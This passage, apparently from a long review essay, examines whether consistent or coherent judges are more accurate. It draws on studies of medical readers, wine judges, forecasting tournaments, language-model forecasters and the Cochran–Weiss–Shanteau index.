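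Despite this difference in knowledge, all groups were right between 54% and 57% of the time, with the experts at 56%. The experts said "don't know" on 11% of trials, compared with less than 5% for the others. When they did answer, they were right 63% of the time, compared with about 57% for non-experts with a background in conservation. The experts may therefore have been slightly better at knowing when not to answer, but seven people are too few to be sure.

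The experts gave the same answer all three times significantly more often than the non-experts did. But they were not reliably more likely to give the right answer all three times, so some of their extra consistency may have come from repeating the same mistakes.

Across all 47 people, consistency correlated at 0.72 with the share of pairs that a person got right every time. Austen and colleagues conclude that more consistent people are also more likely to be consistently accurate. However, part of this correlation is built in, because consistently right answers are themselves consistent answers:

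consistent answers = consistently right + consistently wrong + consistently "don't know"

The "don't know" part was only 2% of all decisions, so we can ignore it. If the other two parts were unrelated and varied equally from person to person, the total would correlate with each at 1/√2, or 0.71. Consistency would then correlate as strongly with repeated mistakes as with repeated successes. The two parts may not have varied equally, but a correlation of 0.72 is little evidence that consistent people were more accurate.

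The participants also tended to repeat their mistakes. They gave the same wrong answer all three times on 27% of pairs, whereas someone who guessed "same" or "different" at random would do so on 12.5%. About two thirds of all wrong answers came from pairs that the person got wrong every time. One possible reason is that the illustrations of a species sometimes differed between the two field guides, so two pictures of one species could look like two species however often someone looked at them.

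Novices can sometimes match experts on both scores and consistency. In *Video assessment of laparoscopic skills by novices and experts* (2017), four novices and four surgeons graded 59 videos of a keyhole-surgery stitching task on a five-point scale. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, and the reliability of repeated ratings was above 0.83. The novices changed their scores more often, but this could have been due to chance. They said they had to watch about 14 videos before they could grade confidently, compared with about 9 for the surgeons. The study did not check the scores against an independent measure, such as whether the stitches held, so it shows only that novices can learn to give roughly the same scores as surgeons.

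Some studies that seem to support a link between expertise and consistency measured agreement between people rather than each person's own consistency. *Reliability of subjective evaluation in assessing elite table tennis players' performance* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that more skilled and experienced observers are more consistent. Players at three skill levels rated strokes from professional matches, sometimes with the end of the rally hidden. The table gives Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.25 when four people rate at random.

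| Four observers in each group | Outcome of rally shown | Outcome hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Advanced players | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Novices | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The novices agreed with each other more than the advanced players did when the outcome was hidden. With so few observers and no significance tests, the order of the groups could easily be due to chance. Every group agreed more when they could see who won the point, probably because they judged the stroke by the result. Gan and colleagues reported repeat ratings only for six advanced players, whose overall ratings correlated at 0.62 to 0.79 with those they gave three weeks later. The study therefore cannot show whether experts' ratings are more consistent over time than novices' are. It also had no independent standard for a good stroke.

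*Exploring the influence of judging experience on individual differences in figure skating* compared three novice judges with three skaters of similar athletic ability. All six scored 30 jumps from the 2019 World Championships on a scale from −5 to +5. The judges' scores were on average 1.06 points away from the official ones and the skaters' 0.91, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges agreed with each other more than the skaters did on five of six specific criteria, such as whether a jump looked effortless, but there was no clear difference in agreement on the final scores. Learning to judge may have taught the judges to look for the same things without making their final scores more accurate. But the official score is an average of other judges' scores, so it is not an independent standard. Nobody scored the jumps twice, so the study could not measure how consistent each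 person was over time.

Expertise can even make people less accurate. *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers* (Larson and Billeter, 2017) found that expertise improved judgements of high-level competitions but worsened judgements of low-level ones. Larson and Billeter attribute this to experts becoming used to nearly ideal performances, which makes them less able to tell weaker ones apart. For example, a concert pianist might hear ten beginners as equally bad and give them all the same low mark every time. The pianist would be very consistent, but a local piano teacher might rank the beginners better.

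Experts are probably somewhat more consistent than novices, but this does not reliably make them more accurate. The evidence is weak because only the bumblebee study compared the two groups on repeated judgements with known answers, and it had just seven experts.

### Accurate and inaccurate experts

Guerriero, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *The Reproducibility of Ultrasonographic Findings of Rectosigmoid Endometriosis Among Examiners*, measured the accuracy and consistency of each of six doctors. The doctors looked for a type of nodule in the bowel wall on 60 stored ultrasound scans, then examined the same scans again two weeks later. Surgery had shown that 17 of the scans contained a nodule. Three doctors were specialists with over 15 years' experience, and three were trainees with less than two years' experience of this kind of ultrasound. The numbers below are calculated from the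 percentages the study reports.

| Doctor | Answers changed (of 60) | Wrong answers (of 60) | Nodules missed (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Trainee 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Specialist 2 | 5 | 16 | 3 |
| Specialist 3 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Trainee 2 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Trainee 3 | 15 | 17 | 4 |

The two most consistent doctors were also the two most accurate. Across all six doctors, the kappa between a doctor's two sets of answers correlates at 0.79 with accuracy. But with only six people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.98. Both measures also come from the same scans, so some of the correlation may be due to luck.

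Judges who are about equally accurate can differ widely in consistency. Specialist 2 and Trainee 3 made almost the same number of mistakes, but the trainee changed three times as many answers. Specialist 2 gave 16 wrong answers and changed only five answers, right or wrong, so at least 11 of the mistakes were the same both times. Most of Specialist 2's mistakes were reports of nodules in patients who had none.

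The difference between these two doctors follows a general rule. If a judge makes yes-or-no decisions and has the same error rate in both rounds, every mistake that disappears must be balanced by a new one. So

flip rate = 2 × error rate × share of errors that do not recur

A judge who is wrong on 10% of cases and repeats half of those errors will change their answer on 10% of cases. One who is wrong on 20% and also repeats half will change their answer on 20%. But a judge who is wrong on 20% and repeats nine tenths of the errors will do so on only 4%, and will look the most consistent of the three. Accurate judges are therefore more consistent than inaccurate ones unless the inaccurate judges repeat a much larger share of their errors. By this formula, Specialist 2 repeated about 84% of errors and Trainee 3 about 56%.

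The link is probably stronger in fingerprint examination, because examiners repeated only 30% of their wrongful exclusions. Ulery and colleagues found that the overall rate of these errors did not change significantly between the two tests, so the formula should apply reasonably well. An examiner who wrongly excludes 5% of matching prints would make that error on only one of the two tests for about 7% of them, and one who wrongly excludes 15% would do so for about 21%. This assumes that careless and careful examiners are equally likely to repeat a mistake, which may not be true.

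The mammogram study that Litvinova and colleagues reanalysed had far more judges, and each read 46 or 58 images twice. But all the repeated images came from healthy women, so any correlation between accuracy and consistency would mostly reflect how willing each radiologist is to recall a woman for further tests.

Consistency is a better sign of accuracy when there are many ways to be wrong. In *Individual differences in eyewitness accuracy across multiple lineups of faces*, people met someone and then tried to find him in six line-ups, three of which did not include him. In the first experiment, 28% were right in all six, and only 5% were consistent about a wrong person. So about 85% of those who stuck to one person throughout had the right one. When the photographs varied more, 5% were right every time and nobody was consistent about a wrong person. People who guess will seldom pick the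 same wrong face repeatedly because a line-up contains several, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

In a third experiment, people who succeeded across the line-ups also tended to do better on two separate tests of recognising unfamiliar faces. Using separate tests meant that accuracy and consistency were not measured on the same answers. But the participants were not experts, and success across six different line-ups is closer to accuracy than to giving the same judgement when shown the same case again.

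Where most errors are slips, the more accurate experts probably tend to be more consistent. The evidence is weak, since it comes mainly from six doctors and a calculation about fingerprint examiners. There is little reason to expect a link between accuracy and consistency where experts share a mistaken rule or a habit such as reporting too many nodules.

### Experienced and inexperienced experts

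Experience seems to improve consistency more dependably than it improves accuracy. In one study from an American trial of heart surgery, 22 physicians read 13 coronary angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries) twice. Some physicians were far more consistent than others, and the consistent ones tended to have more experience. They also agreed more often with their colleagues.

The angiogram study did not compare the readings with an independent standard. Momentary error alone could also explain why the consistent physicians agreed more with their colleagues, since a physician whose readings vary a lot from day to day will disagree with their own earlier readings and with their colleagues'.

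*Reproducibility of Her2/neu scoring in gastric cancer* compared how six qualified pathologists and four trainee pathologists rated stomach tumours stained to reveal the protein HER2. The qualified pathologists were better at reproducing their own and each other's ratings of how strong the staining was. But they had no clear advantage in estimating how much of the tumour had stained or in avoiding false negatives. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

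Experience generally helped in the ultrasound study, but Trainee 1 made fewer mistakes and changed fewer answers than two of the specialists, who had practised for over 15 years.

The type of experience may matter more than the number of years. Austen and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Culverhouse and colleagues, in which experts identified dinoflagellates, a kind of plankton. Experts who had worked with them in the field were 97% consistent on average, compared with 75% for those who had learned about them from books. The field experts were also more accurate. But they were consistent in their wrong identifications too, so asking the same expert to identify a specimen again would seldom have revealed a mistake.

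According to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, professionals such as passport officers probably vary widely in how well they match faces. Neither experience nor specialist training predicts this ability well, and people have limited insight into how good they are at it.

These studies fit the earlier finding, from research on linear models of judges, that experts followed a rule more closely than novices but did not weight the evidence better. The evidence that experience makes judges more consistent is moderate, since it comes from several fields, though the wine judges described below are an exception. The evidence that this extra consistency makes experienced experts more accurate is much weaker.

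### Does a consistent judge stay consistent?

Consistency can help identify good judges only if it lasts. The mammogram study suggests that radiologists differ in consistency, at least within one study. If their flip rates follow a bell curve, the spread implies a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 or 6 points, so it explains no more than about a third of the variance. But the radiologists read the repeated images only twice, so nobody knows whether the most consistent ones would also have been the most consistent on new images a year later.

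Wine competitions could test this, because they run every year and have many judges, who are served some wines more than once without being told. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2013) designed a test of whether a judge gives similar awards to identical wines, and calculated how likely a judge is to pass by chance. When they applied it to a major competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had extensive experience in the wine industry.

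One consistent year is not enough to show that a judge is reliable, so a competition that accredited judges after a single year could be rewarding luck. In Hodgson's earlier experiment, about 10% of 65 to 70 judges kept their scores for identical wines within one medal group. Suppose every judge had the same 10% chance of doing this each year. About seven would succeed in the first year, and on average fewer than one of them would succeed again in the second. If consistency were a lasting trait, most of the seven would succeed again.

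In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) measured how well the ratings of each of 54 judges correlated with those of the other judges at a competition with 2,811 wines. The ratings of about 10% of the judges were indistinguishable from random ones. But like a one-round noise audit, this method cannot distinguish an erratic judge from one with unusual but stable tastes. Bodington describes a programme to keep monitoring the judges, which could eventually show whether the same people do badly each time.

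The longest record comes from Australia, where Gawell and Godden (2008) tested 571 wine experts with hidden duplicates over 15 years and found no systematic change in performance (*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*). The experts were taking a course in wine assessment, so this result probably compares successive groups of participants and does not show that any one person stayed equally consistent. Most of the experts gave clearly different scores to different wines, so their consistency did not come merely from scoring every wine alike.

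The Australian tasters' consistency also depended on the type of wine. Two thirds of them gave red wines significantly repeatable scores, but only half did so for whites. Gawell and Godden suggest that the tasters may have used the colour of red wines to help judge their quality. If so, a taster could repeat a red's score partly by looking at its colour, and a competition that tested its judges only on reds would overestimate how consistently they score whites.

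## Are the best forecasters less noisy?

Forecasting is a good field for studying skill because predicted events either happen or don't, and researchers can score thousands of people on the same questions. In the largest American tournaments, the most accurate forecasters also appear to have been the least noisy. But the researchers estimated noise without asking anyone the same question twice, so their measure differs from how inconsistently a judge rates the same case on different occasions.

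### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which dates from 1950:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers double the score, but all the figures here use the 0 to 1 scale.

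A forecaster gets her best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, it rises to 0.30, and if she says 50%, it rises to 0.25.

Raw average scores can mislead when people answer different questions, since some questions are harder than others and most get easier as the deadline approaches. Researchers therefore often standardise the scores by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered the question and dividing by the standard deviation.

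### Bias, information and noise

A Brier score measures how far off a forecaster was but not why. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents the BIN model, which separates three reasons for the error. The paper introduces the model with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The table shows four forecasters and the Brier score each would average over many rounds.

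| What the forecaster does | Forecasts | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees neither flip | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first flip | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first flip but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.130 |
| Sees one real flip and one unrelated flip, and thinks both count | 0% or 100% | 25% | 0.250 |

The second forecaster's answers vary from round to round, but all of the variation is useful, because their variance and their covariance with the outcome are both 0.0625. The third forecaster has the same information plus a bias. The fourth has the same covariance with the outcome but a variance of 0.1875, and the extra 0.125 is noise. This noise makes the fourth forecaster score worse than the first, who saw nothing.

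The model treats a real event as the result of many signals that push it towards happening or not happening. Their sum is Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's impression of that sum is Z. Z* and Z are latent variables, which means that nobody observes them directly. The model assumes that both follow bell curves and sets the variance of Z* to 1.

| Parameter | Definition | Meaning |
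|---|---|---|
| Bias | mean of Z − mean of Z* | Above zero if forecasts are generally too high, below zero if too low |
| Information | covariance of Z and Z* | From 0 (none) to 1 (perfect) |
| Noise | variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z* | From 0 upwards, with no limit |

The forecaster then turns the impression into a probability:

forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

Φ is the function that converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. A rational forecaster would use the formula if Z contained no bias or noise. A forecaster who knew her impressions were noisy would move her forecasts closer to the base rate (how often such events happen), and the noise would no longer be visible in her answers. The model must therefore assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise.

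### Superforecasters and untrained forecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that named the superforecasters. In one comparison, they looked at untrained people who worked alone and superforecasters who worked in teams, using each person's latest forecast 30 days before the question was resolved. The comparison covered 140 yes-or-no questions, on which "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. A typical question had forecasts from 67 untrained people and 52 superforecasters.

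| | Untrained individuals | Superforecaster teams | Improvement, as a share of the untrained group's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 | |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the total improvement. It is also the clearest difference, since the 95% interval for the gap in noise runs from 0.54 to 0.95, while the interval for the gap in bias includes zero. The superforecasters were also much better informed, but this improved their scores less.

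The three shares depend on how one divides the credit, because noise can hide the effect of information. Satopää and colleagues imagine forecasters who know nothing and answer 0% or 100% at random, which gives a Brier score of 0.50. If they first get perfect information, their score stays the same because their answers are still random, and removing the noise then improves it by 0.50. Removing the noise first improves the score by 0.25, and adding the information then improves it by another 0.25. The model averages over every possible order, so it attributes 0.375 of the 0.50 improvement to removing the noise and 0.125 to adding the information.

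By the model's estimate, about 20% of the events in the comparison happened. Someone who answered 20% to every question would have scored about 0.16, better than the untrained individuals' 0.19. Such a forecaster would resemble Dan, who gave every tree the same height, and would have no idea which events were likelier. The untrained forecasters did have some idea, but their noise and bias cost them more than their information gained. (They could not have known the 20% in advance.)

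Noise was also the main difference between superforecasters and ordinary trained teams over most of the last 60 days of a question. But about ten days before the end, the superforecasters briefly became the more biased group. Satopää and colleagues suspect the superforecasters gave unlikely events a 0% chance too early, hoping many tiny gains would put them at the top of the ranking.

### What does the model count as noise?

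The fourth forecaster in the coin game is noisy in the model's sense, but she would give the same answer every time she saw the same two flips. The model treats any variation in Z that is unrelated to the outcome as noise, including several kinds that a test with repeated questions would miss. For example, one person may always overrate the chance of a coup, or a whole team may misread the same election. Satopää and colleagues also count overconfidence as noise, so a forecaster who always says 95% when the evidence supports 80% adds noise even though her answer never changes.

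The model also gives one noise figure for a whole group, so it can't test whether the most accurate individuals are the least noisy. Separate figures for each forecaster would require estimates of how much information every pair of forecasters shares, and those estimates have to be consistent with one another. For example, two people cannot each hold more than half of all the information and share none of it. Satopää and colleagues do not yet know how to estimate such a model.

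Another difficulty is that superforecasters were selected for their low Brier scores, and Satopää and colleagues concede that noisy forecasters could not have qualified. Still, selecting for low scores does not determine which of the three components will differ most, because someone could also qualify through better information. The superforecasters also worked in teams, which have less noise even without selection. Among untrained people randomly assigned to work alone or in teams, noise was 1.07 for individuals and 0.74 for teams.

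The best reply to the selection objection comes from another randomised comparison, in which some individuals received a short training course in probability.

| | Untrained individuals | Trained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The course taught people to avoid biases, but almost all of the improvement came from lower noise. Trained people may have become better at turning a vague hunch such as "very likely" into a number.

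Some of the estimated noise may also be error in the model itself. If the model describes untrained people less well than superforecasters, the untrained people will look noisier than they are. Satopää and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they found lower noise under every treatment. The model also recovered the correct values from simulated data. In a small experiment, people predicted how computer players would behave in a repeated game, and the researchers added bias, noise or information to what participants saw. The model's estimates reflected these changes.

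The model gets the gap between the untrained individuals and the superforecasters almost right, but it overstates both groups' errors. Putting the published estimates into its formula gives expected Brier scores of about 0.25 and 0.13, whereas the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The finding that noise matters most is therefore more secure than the exact figure of 23.5%.

### Which forecasters will be accurate?

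Other researchers have looked for measures that predict individual accuracy. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collected 89 correlations from 16 studies. The table gives the main ones, with signs set so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier scores on other questions or in another season | 0.36 to 0.75 |
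| Smaller changes when updating a forecast | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Score on a test of coherence | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| More frequent updates | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Tests of numeracy and reasoning | 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Education | 0.03 to 0.13 |

Past accuracy is generally the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy. The correlation of 0.75 comes from 515 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. The researchers split the questions at random into two sets, and each person answered about 21 in each set. The correlation of 0.36 comes from one season of a later tournament. If two halves of a forecaster's record correlate at 0.36, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with either half at no more than 0.6 (the square root of 0.36). Some of the weaker predictors in the table may therefore be better than they look.

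A new forecaster has no record to check. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used two seasons of the later tournament to study how long this problem lasts. Intelligence tests helped predict accuracy at the start, but past performance became the better predictor as results accumulated.

The closest thing the tournaments have to a measure of each person's steadiness is how that person revises their forecasts. Accurate forecasters tend to make many small changes, whereas inaccurate ones tend to make large jumps. But small changes don't prove that a forecaster is less noisy, because someone whose first forecast was good has less to correct. Frequent updates can also improve a score directly if researchers score a forecast for every day a question is open, since up-to-date forecasts are usually more accurate.

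Excess volatility is a measure meant to separate useful changes in a forecast from useless ones. For a rational forecaster, the squared changes, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should on average add up to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. That is 0.25 for someone who starts at 50% and 0.09 for someone who starts at 90%. If a forecaster goes from 50% to 80%, 40% and 90%, and the event then happens, the squares add up to 0.51, about twice the expected total. One such question proves little because the news itself can swing back and forth, but a person whose totals are too high on average is changing their forecasts too much. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that most forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did so consistently.

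Short tests may now replace some of the waiting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, higher than any in the table. Sensitivity to base rates and the ability to revise probabilities correctly in response to evidence predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. But the test also includes real forecasting questions, so it partly measures accuracy directly. Two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a cutoff there would have rejected the other third.

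### Are differences between experts just luck?

Records and tests can identify good forecasters only if some people really are better than others. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) tested the random expert hypothesis, which holds that differences in experts' performance come from chance, such as a good or bad day or a lucky choice of questions.

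They used 49 studies in which 516 experts estimated quantities in their own fields, from volcanic hazards to air traffic controllers' errors. For each quantity, an expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The researchers knew or later learned the true values, so they could check how often the values fell where each expert said they would. By the usual statistical standard, only 133 of the 516 experts gave ranges compatible with the results.

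For each question in a study, Cooke and colleagues then randomly assigned the real experts' answers to imaginary experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times. If real experts differ only by luck, a real panel's scores should look like those of a scrambled panel. If some experts are reliably good, scrambling will mix their answers with other people's and the high scores will disappear.

If the random expert hypothesis were true, the real panel's average score would exceed 95% of the scrambled ones in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, on average. It did so in 20, and the chance of that would be less than one in ten trillion.

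This is strong evidence that something about an expert carries over from one question to the next. It may be a habit rather than knowledge, because an expert who habitually gives ranges that are too narrow will also do badly on question after question. The test also can't show that the differences between experts last. If experts answer all the questions in one sitting, a bad day will affect every answer and look like a lasting trait. The forecasting tournaments are better evidence that the differences last, since forecasters' rankings in one season correlated at 0.37 and 0.44 with their rankings in the next. Neither the test nor the tournaments show whether better experts would give more similar answers if asked the same question again.

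### Is coherence a sign of skill?

Coherence, the logical fit between a forecaster's answers to different questions, is easier to check than consistency because the forecaster doesn't have to forget an earlier answer first. Predd and colleagues (2009), whose result *Probability Contracts* (2026) cites, also proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, which is a reason to expect coherent forecasters to do better.

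If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, lowering both figures by 10 percentage points makes them add up to 100%.

| | Total Brier score if it rains | Total Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Making the forecasts coherent is certain to improve them in total, but only slightly. Their accuracy depends far more on whether rain was the right thing to expect, which can't be determined from coherence. The improvement is also guaranteed only for the total, and the forecast for rain alone gets worse if it rains.

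In people, coherence predicts accuracy fairly well. Besides the correlations of 0.39 and 0.50 in the table, Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study in which coherence errors and accuracy errors correlated at 0.68. Coherence may be a sign of skill mainly because both depend on understanding probability.

AI forecasters make this question easier to study because they will answer thousands of related questions separately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten logical rules. It measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. The table shows how the size of the violations correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means the less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

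| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in different words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about rewording comes closest to testing whether a forecaster repeats a judgement, but it predicted accuracy much less well than the first rule. One possible reason is that a forecaster can satisfy some rules with little effort. A model that assigns 50% to everything satisfies the second and third rules but fails the first, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

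Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both coherence and forecasting. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly below the correlations for all ten rules combined. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy a rule, they became more coherent on that rule but not reliably more accurate.

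Violations of a logical rule can also come from inconsistency. If a model's answer to the same question varies from 60% to 70%, its answers to related questions will seldom fit together. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separated the two problems in seven recent models. The models read short records, such as a news source's past errors, and answered related questions about them. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the source is careful, and says that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it isn't. The model should then give the report a 74% chance of being true (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). Potash asked some of the questions in three different wordings to see whether any gap between the model's own answer and the calculated one stayed the same.

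Two models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average gap, equivalent to about six percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's answers varied about as much but also had a larger contradiction that remained under every wording.

In all seven models, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, because two answers that should be equal but differ cannot both be right. In a rough comparison between models based on Potash's figures, those whose gaps varied less with wording tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.75), as did those with smaller lasting contradictions (0.68). Seven models are too few to show which of the two matters more, but this is some of the most direct evidence that steadier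 judges are more accurate.

Removing incoherence from forecasts afterwards helps less than one might hope. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast 1,587 questions and related questions they had generated. They then tried several ways to improve the forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations (probabilities that should add up to 100%) |
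|---|---|---|
| Replace the forecasts with the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Use a language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Use a model trained to reconcile the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |

Two methods made the forecasts perfectly coherent, but one of them also made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten runs, which reduces run-to-run noise, improved accuracy more than either method and also removed much of the incoherence. The trained model did best, but without access to the reasoning its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helped because it contained evidence about which of two conflicting forecasts was wrong.

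Learning to be accurate may also make forecasters more coherent. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions made it more coherent. If forecasters do become coherent as they learn to be accurate, coherence will be a useful sign of skill in those who weren't trained to be coherent, but a poor one in those who have learned to pass coherence checks.

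## Can skilled judges be identified when nobody knows the right answers?

Researchers can often identify the better judges without an answer key, because skilled judges tend to give the same answer when asked again and to agree with each other. One method measures how consistent each judge is, another measures how much judges agree, and a third uses a statistical model to estimate the judges' errors and the right answers together. All three have done fairly well when tested on questions with known answers, but each can fail when judges make systematic mistakes.

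### Discrimination divided by inconsistency

Weiss and Shanteau, the psychologists who required experts to show both consistency and discrimination, combined the two in a ratio called the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical ratings, discrimination is the mean square between cases, and inconsistency is the mean square between repeated judgements of the same case. The calculation is like the one for the three teachers' marks, but is done separately for each judge.

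Ada, the accurate forester, gives the four trees average heights of 10, 14.5, 18 and 21.5 metres. These differ from her overall average of 16 by −6, −1.5, 2 and 5.5. The squares of these differences add up to 72.5. We double that because each average comes from two estimates, then divide by three degrees of freedom to get 48.3. Her two estimates of each tree differ by 0, 1, 0 and 1 metres. Half the sum of the squares of these differences is 1, and dividing by four trees gives 0.25.

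| | Ada | Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Inconsistency | 0.25 | 28.5 |
| CWS | 193 | 1.9 |

On a test with many trees, someone who wrote down random heights would score about 1. But with only four trees, random answers would reach Cleo's 1.9 more than a quarter of the time, so her score is very weak evidence that she can tell the trees apart.

Ben repeats every figure exactly, so his inconsistency is zero and his score is infinite. He scores higher than Ada even though all his estimates are five metres too high. Dan, who gives every tree the same height, gets no score because both parts of the ratio are zero.

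The index contains less new information than it seems to. When a judge rates each case twice,

reliability = (CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1)

Reliability here means the version of the intraclass correlation that counts any overall shift in a judge's scores between the two occasions as error. A CWS score of 3 corresponds to a reliability of 0.50, the average for wine judges, and a score of 21 corresponds to the meteorologists' 0.91. If everyone judges the same cases, CWS and this reliability rank the judges in the same order.

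### Arithmetic, golf and aircraft

A team led by Weiss tested the index in 2009 on two tasks with known answers. In one, 20 students added and multiplied numbers in their heads. There were 64 problems at each of three levels of difficulty for both operations, and every problem appeared twice. The numbers stayed on screen for only three to five seconds, so that students would estimate the answer rather than work it out.

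In the other task, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. The researchers calculated CWS from how far the ball travelled, without using the target's location. They also measured how close each person's responses were to the group's average. The table shows how well each measure ranked people by accuracy.

| Rank correlation with accuracy | Arithmetic | Golf |
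|---|---|---|
| CWS | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Closeness to the group's average | 0.70 | 0.89 |

CWS was correlated with accuracy in both tasks, but the correlations are imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.02 to 0.75 for arithmetic and 0.17 to 0.90 for golf. The researchers also calculated accuracy and CWS from the same responses, which makes the link look stronger than it would on fresh problems. The group's average was a better guide than CWS in both tasks, probably because few participants shared a systematic mistake.

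The scores didn't follow the difficulty of the problems. One of the best students scored 16.8 when adding pairs of two-digit numbers and 22.6 when adding pairs of three-digit numbers, despite making larger errors on the three-digit problems. The score rose because larger sums are further apart, which increases discrimination. As with correlations, judges can be compared fairly only if they see the same cases.

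In realistic simulations of air traffic control, controllers with higher CWS scores made fewer separation errors (letting aircraft get too close to each other). In another set of simulations, scores fell when there were more planes to direct. Scores also kept rising with training after the number of accidents had stopped falling, so the index may reveal improvement that accident counts cannot, because accidents are rare.

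Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in descriptions of flights affected by weather. CWS scores did not rise with flight experience or differ significantly between the three groups. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

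Pauley and colleagues suspected that people were remembering their earlier ratings, so they added a task designed to interfere with memory and tested a new group of qualified pilots. This time, CWS scores increased with flight experience. The researchers concluded that the revised procedure was more valid, but the second study also left out the students, so the new procedure may not explain the different result. Neither study checked whether pilots with high scores judged the risks correctly.

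A judge can get a high score by consistently relying on something irrelevant. An examiner who marks essays strictly by length will give each essay the same mark if she marks it again, and will give essays of different lengths different marks. She will score higher than a colleague who reads each essay carefully and sometimes changes his mind. Weiss and Shanteau acknowledged this problem. Because of it, somebody who knows the field still has to decide which responses are worth measuring.

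### Why agreement can predict accuracy

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions independently. One is right with probability a, and the other with probability c. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

expected agreement = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

If we compare two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ against the same colleague, their expected agreement with the colleague differs by

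difference = (a₂ − a₁) × (2c − 1)

The last part is positive if the colleague is right more than half the time. In that case, the more accurate judge will agree with the colleague more often.

| Colleague is right | Agreement of a judge who is right 80% of the time | Agreement of a judge who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 74% | 58% |
| 70% of the time | 62% | 54% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
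| 40% of the time | 44% | 48% |

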